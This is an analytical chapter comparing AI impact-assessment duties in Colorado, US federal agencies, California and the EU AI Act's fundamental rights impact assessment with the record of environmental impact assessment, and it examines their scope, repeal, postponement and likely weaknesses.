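New York City barely enforced its audit law, but employers still published audits under it. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which included a duty to assess the impact of AI systems, and replaced it two years later without enforcing it. US federal agencies have had a similar duty since 2024, and although it rests only on White House memoranda, it has outlasted Colorado's statute.

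### What Colorado's 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions that significantly affected someone's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A system's output only needed to assist the decision and be able to change the outcome for the system to count as a substantial factor. An employer therefore could not have avoided the Act by cutting a score's weight from 40% to 30%, the way the bank in Manhattan could.

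Suppose a large landlord in Denver rents software that scores prospective tenants. The landlord, or a contractor it hired, would have had to complete an impact assessment when it started using the software, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe:

- the software's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
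- the data the software used and the results it produced
- how the landlord measured performance, and the software's known limitations
- what the landlord told applicants, and how it monitored the software in use.

The landlord had to include only what it reasonably knew or could find out, so it could have excused gaps by saying its vendor withheld information. It also had to analyse only one harm, discrimination. The legislature had therefore already excluded the indirect social effects that proponents were expected to leave out when scoping their assessments.

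The landlord had to keep every assessment until at least three years after it last used the software. The attorney general could require the landlord to hand over a copy within 90 days, but the Act exempted assessments from the state's open records law, so tenants and researchers would not have seen them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to write an assessment if they used the software as intended and did not train it on their own data. But they had to show consumers any comparable assessment the developer had given them, so a small landlord's tenants might have read more about the software than a large landlord's tenants.

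Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A firm that followed all its steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care against discrimination, which gave firms a good reason to write assessments and to word them defensively. The Act also required firms to check their systems for discrimination every year and report any they found to the attorney general within 90 days. Most environmental laws require less follow-up, although having to report discrimination may discourage firms from looking for it carefully.

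### Delay and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*. The original start date was 1 February 2026. In August 2025, after businesses complained that the law was complex and they were not ready, the legislature met in special session and moved the date to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

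In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the Act in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. It adds that an executive order by President Trump against state AI laws had also complicated matters. The legislature passed a replacement on 12 May and Governor Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*.

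The lawsuit probably sped up a change that was already coming. Lawmakers had spent two years on delays and failed amendments, according to the National Law Review, and a state policy group had already proposed a replacement (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*). The replacement did not end the case immediately. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's challenge was still pending and might delay the new law too.

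The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old one was due to start. Firms may therefore have legally owed assessments for the second half of 2026, but the only official who could penalise them had said he would not. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, calls the old Act "never implemented". Some firms may have written assessments to prepare for the old Act, but outsiders have no right to see them.

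### What the new law kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty to assess impacts. The legislature removed the assessment and mostly kept, in a revised form, the rights to notice, correction and human review that were already in the 2024 Act, though law firms' summaries tend to describe a shift from risk assessment to transparency and consumer rights.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
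|---|---|---|
| Before a decision | Impact assessment, and notice to the person | Notice to the person, which can be a prominent public notice |
| After a refusal | Main reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the software's role; on request, a way to correct factual errors, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
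| Checks for discrimination | Every year, with a duty to report any found | None |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after last use | Evidence of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The new law is stricter in one respect, because it defines human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overrule the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. Firms remain liable under existing discrimination law, and Colorado's privacy law stays in place.

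PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the state has shifted its focus from the technology to real-world outcomes. That is fair for one refused tenant, who may gain more from a proper review than from an assessment she cannot read, but it is much less convincing for a group. Suppose the landlord's software wrongly rejects 20% of applicants who speak little English but only 2% of everyone else. Everyone it rejects gets a notice. Correcting their data won't help if the data are accurate, and the law gives them no right to correct a score. A few may ask for a review and win. But the landlord never has to calculate the 20% error rate, though the 2024 Act might have required it to.

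Enforcement will also be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

### The argument over the rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office filed a draft in August 2026, scheduled a public hearing for 26 October, and issued a revised draft in early October, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

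One dispute is about screening. The law applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the October draft, the attorney general would presume material influence whenever the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had looked at it, and the decision agreed with it. A firm could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

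In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it is triggered even when a careful reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but it makes sense for the landlord to produce the evidence, because the landlord knows how its reviewer worked and the refused tenant does not.

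The Chamber also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and a published estimate of the costs. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber points out that this offer would not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups complained about the timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

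Consumer groups want stronger rules. In a joint comment, the privacy campaign group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer testified that many of its provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Even the strictest rules could hardly bring back the impact assessment, because the attorney general can only implement the statute, which no longer requires one.

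### California's narrower duty

California now comes closest to imposing a comparable duty on private firms. Regulations under its consumer privacy law require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone, and give it until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. But Zweifel-Keegan explains that the law covers only businesses that have revenue above about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling personal data. The technology must also substantially replace human decision-making, which it doesn't do if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A landlord in California could therefore avoid this trigger for an assessment by training its staff to review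 the scores in this way. Tenants would benefit if the review were genuine, but the landlord would initially decide whether it was.

### The federal memoranda

In March 2024, under President Biden, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that set minimum safeguards, including an impact assessment, for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. The Trump administration issued its own memorandum in April 2025 and kept the assessment. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) treats the two documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow.

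The 2025 memorandum applies to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists purposes it presumes are high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and access to public housing. If the welfare agency from the earlier example were a US federal agency, its use of the software would probably be presumed high-impact. An official could still overturn that presumption by explaining in writing that the score was not a principal basis for decisions. A caseworker's involvement would not be enough, because OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

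The agency must complete the assessment before it uses the system. The assessment must cover the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The comparison with the existing process could provide a baseline, which environmental forecasts often lacked, although OMB also accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of figures.

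Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met these requirements, and had to stop any use that did not. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary of it.

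In early 2026, agencies were still working towards the April deadline. OMB does not appear to have withdrawn the memorandum since then, but its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2024 list had 1,757 entries. According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, about 13% of uses, or roughly 230, could affect rights or safety, and agencies had completed assessments for more than 80% of those by 16 December 2024.

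The 2025 list had 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally, counts 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact.

| Safeguard, for 445 high-impact uses | In place | In progress | Not applicable | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
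| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies reported completed assessments for 37 of the 445 uses, or 8%, compared with over 80% previously. But they left the question blank for another 317 uses. If they had completed assessments for all of those, the share would be 354 ÷ 445, or 80%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 80%. Some of the 317 may not have been in use yet, in which case no assessment was due. The definition had also changed since 2024, and the agencies were reporting before the new deadline. The change of memorandum in effect gave every agency more time, including those that had already reported finishing their assessments.

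FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed the required assessments but said they were working on them. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told the outlet that it was extremely difficult to learn from the department's inventory who was doing the oversight or testing. If agencies fill in the next inventory, it should show how many uses met the deadline. No government-wide count of waivers seems to exist, so someone would have to compile one from the agencies' separate summaries.

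The figures on screening are just as hard to interpret. The news site FedScoop reports that most of the high-impact uses are at Veterans Affairs, followed by Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. The health department has one of the longest lists but reported very few high-impact uses, which FedScoop found surprising given its public health mission. NASA also reported few and explained that most of its systems were still in research. The Export-Import Bank and two financial regulators reported none. These agencies may be right, but each classified its own systems, as US agencies do in environmental screening. The published explanations for taking a use off the presumed list would be a good way to check their classifications.

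### Repeal before first use

Nothing in the environmental record suggested what would happen in Colorado. The US National Environmental Policy Act is still in force despite the recent cutbacks. All the expectations drawn from environmental assessment are about how people behave under a legal duty, so they depend on that duty existing.

The literature on environmental assessment may make such laws look more durable than they are, because researchers can compare reports or audit predictions only where a law lasted long enough to produce them. A law that a legislature repealed in its second year would have left almost nothing to examine.

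Colorado's Act was also unusually exposed to opposition, because its opponents had more than 20 months between its signature and its first start date, and then another five. During that time businesses could cite the expected cost, but supporters had no example of a tenant whom an assessment had helped. Environmental assessment in the United States, by contrast, began as a duty on federal agencies, which do not normally lobby or sue to abolish their own obligations. By the time critics of environmental assessment were well organised, it had specialist staff, court rulings and residents who had used it.

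Who bears the duty seems to matter more than the type of legal instrument. A memorandum is much easier to withdraw than a statute, yet the federal requirement, set by memorandum, survived a change of president and party, while Colorado's statutory requirement lasted less than two years under the governor who had signed it. The federal duty falls on the government, and Colorado's fell mainly on private firms. Canada's directive, which also binds only government departments, has lasted since 2019. Three cases are too few to establish the pattern, and New York City's law has lasted even though it binds private employers, perhaps because it requires so little of them. The EU has also postponed duties under its AI Act, which bind both public bodies and companies.

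## The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment for AI

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act is one of the duties the EU has postponed. From 2 December 2027, some deployers will have to assess, before using a high-risk system, how it could affect people's rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social support. No deployer has had to carry out an FRIA yet, so any judgement of how the duty will work is a forecast. But the EU has four decades of practice with environmental assessment, so the two duties can be compared within one legal system.

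### Who must assess, and what they must write

The Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. *Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess any listed system they use, except in critical infrastructure. Other private deployers must assess only systems used to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

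The welfare agency from the earlier example would have to assess its housing software, because it is a public body and the list includes decisions on public benefits. A private bank in Milan would have to assess software that scores loan applicants but not software that scores job applicants, although the Act treats both as high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

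The assessment must cover six things:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

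The last item covers what happens after something goes wrong. Article 27 doesn't require the agency to compare the software with alternatives, reduce a risk before launch, or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An environmental report has to address at least the first two.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*, which reproduces the text). Suppose 40 towns buy the same housing software and all rely on the vendor's assessment. This avoids repetition, but one of the towns may have hundreds of farm workers who live in caravans and have no registered address. The assessment could miss them, because the vendor has no reason to look for them and the town itself decides whether its case is similar enough.

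The agency must update the assessment if it considers that something in it has changed. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority doesn't have to reply, and the agency can start using the software without waiting for an answer. If the authority has allowed early use of a system for an exceptional reason such as public security, the agency may be exempt from notifying it.

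Penalties for skipping the assessment will vary from country to country. The Act sets large EU-wide fines for breaches of a deployer's other main duties but not of Article 27, so each member state has to set its own penalty. Each state may also decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

### What becomes public

Public authorities must register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, and the entry must include a summary of the assessment's findings. For the housing software, a refused applicant could read the summary but not the full assessment. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use, so the public may see nothing of their assessments. Police, border and asylum authorities register many of their systems in a section closed to the public, and do not have to include the summary there.

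These gaps leave out some of the people with most at stake, such as asylum seekers. They also mean that researchers will mainly be able to study what public bodies choose to put in a summary. Canadian departments have to publish their answers to the questionnaire, which gives outsiders far more information.

Official bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents they need for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test of the system. Since the 2026 amendment to the Act, requests for documents must go through that authority, which must respond "without undue delay". These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask the agency directly.

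### How a provider can take a system off the list

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, it improves the result of work a person has already finished, it looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or it only prepares material for an assessment.

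A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Software that scores housing applicants almost certainly does that, so its vendor could not avoid the high-risk category by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. This rule is much firmer than New York City's, which lets a bank escape the audit by giving the score less weight.

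The harder cases will be tools that sort and summarise. Suppose the vendor also sells a program that checks whether applications are complete and puts incomplete ones at the back of the queue. The vendor could call that a narrow procedural task. The agency would then not have to assess the program's impact, even if families without a fixed address waited longest because they most often lack a document.

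The provider decides whether to classify its system as high-risk, and it has an incentive not to, because that classification brings extensive duties on testing, documentation and data quality. Its decision also determines whether its customers have to carry out a FRIA.

The provider must write down its reasons before it sells the system, show them to the authorities on request, and register the system in the public part of the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The amendment that followed, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to publish a brief summary of their reasons or a list of the countries where they sell the system, so the public will see which of the four conditions a provider relied on but not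 why it thinks the condition applies.

That change matters because a one-line reason would have given a rival, a journalist or an equality commission something to dispute. The authorities can still ask for the full reasoning, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they will have very little information to help them choose which entries to question.

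### The postponement, and the systems it leaves out

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published the amendment that delayed it by 16 months. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

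Late standards are a better excuse for providers than for deployers, because the welfare agency does not need a technical standard to work out whom its software might harm. But the agency does need information that the provider must supply under the same rules. It also had no official template to fill in, as *Proposing PaFRIA*, which suggests how to involve affected people in these assessments, pointed out before the postponement.

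The amendment also affects systems already in use. The high-risk rules will not apply to a system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. The exception is for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The consequences differ a good deal between deployers:

- The Milan bank starts using its loan software in October 2027. It owes no assessment until the design changes significantly, which may never happen.
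- The welfare agency starts using its housing software in the same month. It has until August 2030.
- A second bank buys the loan software in 2029, with the design unchanged since 2027. It appears to owe no assessment either, because the amendment's preamble counts from the date when the first unit of that "type and model" went on the market.

The third case gives vendors a reason to release products before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. The effect will depend on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, and if the authorities treat retraining as a significant change, the exemption will end quickly. If they don't, much of private credit scoring could stay outside Article 27 for years.

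As in the United States, public bodies have the firmer obligation because, unlike private firms with older systems, they have a deadline.

### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's rights agency. The questions follow the order of Article 27, starting with the deployer's own process and then covering the affected groups, the risks, oversight and complaints. A draft explanatory notice explains which deployers must carry out an assessment, when they must do so, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

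The final version will be compulsory, and the Commission plans to turn it into an online tool on its information platform for the AI Act. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Deployers that will have to carry out an assessment had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many applied, the AI Office will select volunteers from a mix of countries, sectors and sizes.

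Like Canada's questionnaire, a compulsory form stops an agency from leaving out a question but can miss a harm peculiar to one place. Article 27 provides for no separate scoping step in which an outsider could add the caravans to the list. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises researchers on EU-funded projects to start with planning, scoping and risk identification, and discusses participation separately, but this advice does not legally bind deployers.

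The amendment also made it easier to reuse a data protection assessment. The original text, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, provided that the FRIA would "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. Now the agency may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This saves it from describing the same software twice. It could also improve the FRIA, because a data protection assessment has to consider whether the use of data is necessary and proportionate, a question Article 27 does not mention. But if the data protection assessment neglected the people affected, an agency that copies from it will repeat the omission.

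Deployers can also draw on work from outside the Commission. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that Catalonia's data protection authority released a free desktop program that rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects. A deployer could use the ratings to think through its answers, but it will still have to submit them on the official form once that is final. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out elements for a model template two years before the Commission's draft.

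### The quarry and the housing software under EU law

| Stage | Quarry, under the environmental directive | Housing software, under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Size thresholds, or a decision by a public authority with published reasons | A list of uses, from which the provider can exempt its own system |
| Scoping | An opinion from the authority, if the company asks | Six fixed elements and a standard form |
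| Drafting | The company, using competent experts | The agency, with no rule on expertise |
| Public comment | At least 30 days, before the decision | None required |
| Decision | The authority may refuse or attach conditions | The agency decides for itself and notifies the authority |
| Follow-up | Monitoring of significant harm | Updates when the agency thinks they are needed, plus general monitoring duties |

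Developers tried early on to get round the thresholds for environmental assessment. Ireland had required assessments of peat extraction only for sites of 50 hectares or more. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice noted that no peat project had been assessed, although machines were steadily destroying valuable bogs. It ruled that a country could not set thresholds by size alone and ignore a site's location or the combined effect of several projects, and that developers could not avoid the directive by splitting projects up. In 2008 it applied the same principle to Madrid, which had divided the rebuilding of its ring road into separate schemes.

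Article 27 has no such case law, and it may need some. An agency could buy one program to check documents, a second to estimate each household's needs and a third to rank households on the waiting list. The first might qualify for the exemption on its own, even though a household's place on the list would depend on all three. A court could extend the reasoning about bogs to software, but the argument would be harder to make than it is for combined areas of land, because the AI Act classifies each system by its intended purpose.

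A 2014 reform of the environmental directive required expertise both from the developer's team, which drafts the report, and from the authority that examines it. If the authority is also the developer, as when a council builds a road, the member state must separate the officials who promote the project from those who judge it. By contrast, Article 27 of the AI Act lets the same team at a welfare agency choose the software, assess it and approve it.

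The agency also does not have to consult outsiders. *Proposing PaFRIA* notes that the AI Act's preamble suggests deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but the preamble is not binding. Environmental assessors reliably consulted Indigenous peoples only where the law required it, so most agencies will probably treat consultation under Article 27 as optional.

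The 2014 reform also added the directive's follow-up duties, including monitoring in proportion to a project's size and effects. The quarry's permit might therefore specify how many years its dust gauge must run. Nobody issues a permit for the housing software, so an outsider has no document in which to write such a condition.

The AI Act offers some protections that the quarry's neighbours lack. The vendor has to test the software and disclose how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A quarry company has no supplier who must provide such figures. The agency has to monitor the software in use, and if it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and alert the market surveillance authority. A refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the software's role in the decision, and anyone can complain to the authority, which can order corrections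 or take the system off the market.

The amendment also allows deployers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias. A police force in the EU could therefore make a stronger case for keeping the kind of data that South Wales Police had deleted. But the amendment explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Deployers must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so a later auditor may be unable to repeat the check.

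Most of these protections take effect only after the software is running. By contrast, the environmental directive's strongest check, the power to refuse a project, applies when the plan is easiest to change.

### Whether a form helps people notice harm

The AI Act relies heavily on a questionnaire, so it matters whether filling one in changes what people notice. FRA's *Hochrisiko-KI* (2025), a press release from the EU's rights agency about an interview study, reports that many organisations working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. A form with good questions could clearly help them, but there is little direct evidence that it would.

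Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tried three existing impact assessment forms on 38 students in a university course on AI ethics. Students played roles such as product manager or machine learning scientist, and each team completed one form for one of two imaginary generative AI systems. Comparing the students' answers before and after the exercise, the researchers found preliminary signs that it changed how students saw the risks and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with them. The students also criticized the forms and doubted that they could foresee or prevent harm.

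The result is encouraging but modest. Students who choose an ethics course are unusually willing participants, and nobody's budget depended on their answers. Discussing an invented system for an hour might have changed their views even without a form.

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners and AI Compliance Experts* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a template with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, drawing on the AI Act and two other frameworks. They used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Then 8 practitioners from the company and 5 compliance experts evaluated the result. These evaluators thought it contained the information an assessment needs, and they could imagine using it while designing a system as well as for compliance.

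This is evidence that professionals like the template, which matters because people tend to fill in badly designed forms carelessly. It doesn't show that they found harms they would have missed without it. Neither study compared the harms listed on the form with the harms that later happened.

The Commission could improve its trial at little cost by having two teams assess the same housing software, one with the draft questionnaire and one with a blank page, and asking an outsider to compare the effects each team found. If only the team with the questionnaire thought of families who stop applying, that would be a good reason to keep the relevant question. The public call asks deployers to apply the template to their own systems but does not mention such a comparison.

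### What to look for after December 2027

Providers will probably keep most sorting and summarising tools out of the high-risk category, but the rule on profiling will keep most tools that score people in it. The EU database will make this easier to check than in New York, where nobody could tell which of the employers that disclosed nothing had exempted themselves. A researcher could sample 100 exempted tools used in public benefits and ask the agencies how they use them. The expectation that self-screening keeps serious systems out of the high-risk category is right for the EU if 40 of those tools affect who gets help or how long people wait, and wrong if only two or three do. Older systems need a separate count because many will not appear in the database.

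The prediction that assessments will start too late is also easy to test. Article 27 requires an assessment only before first use, so an agency could sign the contract and install the software before writing one. The market surveillance authority will know when each deployer notified it of its assessment, and public bodies must announce the larger contracts they award. The prediction is wrong if most assessments come before the contract.

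The expectation about outside pressure is harder to apply, because nobody has tested which routes to court will work. Unlike villagers, who can challenge a quarry's assessment, a refused applicant has no specific right under the AI Act to challenge a FRIA, though national administrative law may give her one. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions against companies that break the AI Act, so CECU or a similar group might sue a bank that had skipped its assessment. A court would have to accept that the omission harmed consumers. For most public agencies, the main outside pressure will come from the market surveillance authority, and FRA has called for such bodies to get more money, staff and technical support. The expectation is wrong if agencies often redesign or drop systems after assessing them in countries where the authority has never questioned an assessment.

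Article 27 handles scoping better than the environmental record would suggest. It requires the deployer to describe its own process and how staff will oversee the software, and specific requirements like these have tended to direct assessors' attention. The welfare agency will therefore probably write something about caseworkers who trust the score too much, though it would have to do more than mention them to pass the test from the Uganda case. Families who never apply are less likely to appear in the assessment, because the software never processes their data and the agency may not think of them as affected. The expectation is wrong if most assessments deal properly with effects like these two.

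Researchers may be unable to count "low risk" verdicts, since Article 27 does not require a verdict. They could more usefully check whether the summaries in the database contain the evidence specified in the expectation on drafting, such as test results for particular groups. A summary will probably omit most of this evidence even if the full assessment contains it, so researchers could request the full documents from public bodies under freedom of information laws. If most of those documents contained the evidence, the expectation about unverifiable reasoning would be wrong.

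Follow-up looks like the weakest part. Article 27 requires neither a target nor a baseline, and the agency decides when its assessment is out of date. The Act requires deployers to keep the software's automatic records, but the minimum period is six months. A family that wins its appeal after eight months could find that the record of its score has been deleted, leaving it unable to learn why the software was wrong. This prediction will be wrong if most assessments include at least one figure that someone could later check, and if updates report how the results compared with it. Public bodies have until August 2030 to bring the systems they already use into compliance, so a fair count won't be possible before then.

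## Where AI assessments repeat the environmental record and where they differ

| Expectation from the environmental record | Privacy assessments | Canada | New York City | Colorado and US agencies | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: deployers keep most systems out of full assessment | Partly seen | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Scoping: assessments miss indirect social effects | Seen | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
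| Drafting: assessments find low or manageable risks, for reasons outsiders cannot check | Partly seen | Partly seen | Partly seen | Untested | Untested |
| Follow-up: few predictions are checkable, and deployers check few of them | Partly seen | Untested | Partly seen | Untested | Untested |
| Outside enforcement: systems change mainly where outsiders can sue | Not seen | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

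Seventeen of the 25 entries are "untested", for different reasons. No deployer in the EU has to do an assessment until December 2027. Colorado repealed its requirement without ever enforcing it, and US agencies left most of the relevant fields in their inventories blank. Canadian departments publish their assessments, so a researcher could check how all of them treat indirect effects, but the studies so far have looked at other things. In New York, nobody knows how many employers use software the law covers, and the auditors can't choose which harms they examine.

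"Partly seen" mostly means the evidence is mixed. Paid auditors in New York often published unfavourable figures, which is evidence against the expectation about drafting. But readers often couldn't tell whose data the figures came from. Privacy assessors send many systems on to a full assessment, yet some US agencies never assessed systems that the law plainly covered.

The expectations drawn from the environmental record clearly failed only on outside enforcement. The privacy cases show that the expectation about enforcement must be broadened to include anyone outside the project team who can demand answers, in court or otherwise.

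These results are too limited to show whether the environmental record is a good guide. But we can already ask whether the causes of past failures in environmental assessment are also present in AI, and whether AI adds new causes.

### The same incentives

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst explains that an impact assessment is most useful when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people building it could estimate them but have too little reason to, and the public has no other way to find out. AI fits this description well. But if only the builder has the information, the builder has to help write the assessment, and outsiders will struggle to judge its quality. The conditions that make the best case for assessing AI are therefore also a reason to expect the failures seen in assessments of mines and roads.

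An organisation that judges its own assessment can also decide what the law means. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) borrow the term "legal endogeneity" for this in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. The welfare agency from the earlier example might define an "impact" as an error in processing an application, and then truthfully report very few impacts.

Adding a regulator only partly solves the problem. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, warn that a regulator dealing only with developers may come to depend on them to define and measure the effects. This closely resembles the record in British Columbia, where official findings on significance almost always matched the developer's. The parallel most strengthens the expectations about screening and drafting, because in both an interested party makes the first judgements and others find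 them hard to correct.

A company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, so an AI developer's lawyers may also prefer that nobody measure the danger. A quarry company has the same motive not to monitor the village wells, but the villagers will notice when the wells run dry, whereas an applicant refused by an AI system cannot see its error rate. Follow-up is therefore likely to be weaker for AI unless the law forces companies to disclose information, as it sometimes does. In the 2022 paper, Metcalf and colleagues describe how drivers used European data protection law to make two ride-hailing companies disclose data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

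### No permit to refuse, and victims who never meet

NEPA reaches private companies because their projects need federal money or a federal permit, as Selbst explains. The permit also lets objectors sue the agency that accepted the assessment, which is much easier than suing the developer, because a case against a private company requires proof of more direct harm. If a deployer can switch on its software without anyone's approval, objectors have no agency decision to challenge.

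American courts also require an injury that is concrete, particular to the person suing, and either actual or imminent. Many harms from software are hard to show in those terms. Metcalf and colleagues recount a case in which Black video creators sued YouTube, alleging that its software restricted their videos because of race. The creators cited an allegation that a researcher at Google, which has the same parent company as YouTube, had complained about biased filtering tools. The court said it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools. YouTube had no duty to publish documents that could have settled the question.

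People harmed by a quarry are usually neighbours, so they can compare problems with their wells, share an expert and fill a public meeting. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the harms of automated decisions as often dispersed and hard to anticipate. If housing software wrongly flags 200 applicants across a region, each may think they were just unlucky. A class action could bring them together, but only after someone has noticed the pattern.

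Because no permit is required and victims are scattered, outside pressure is rarer for AI assessments, so fewer of them should lead to changes than the environmental record suggests. They are also less likely to improve over time as some environmental assessments did. Lawsuits under NEPA helped push agencies to consider whether they were putting harmful projects in poor and already polluted neighbourhoods. That pressure is now weaker even in the United States. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) describes 2025 as the start of the most far-reaching cutback in the Act's 55 years. Much of the American record therefore comes from a time when agencies had more to fear from the courts.

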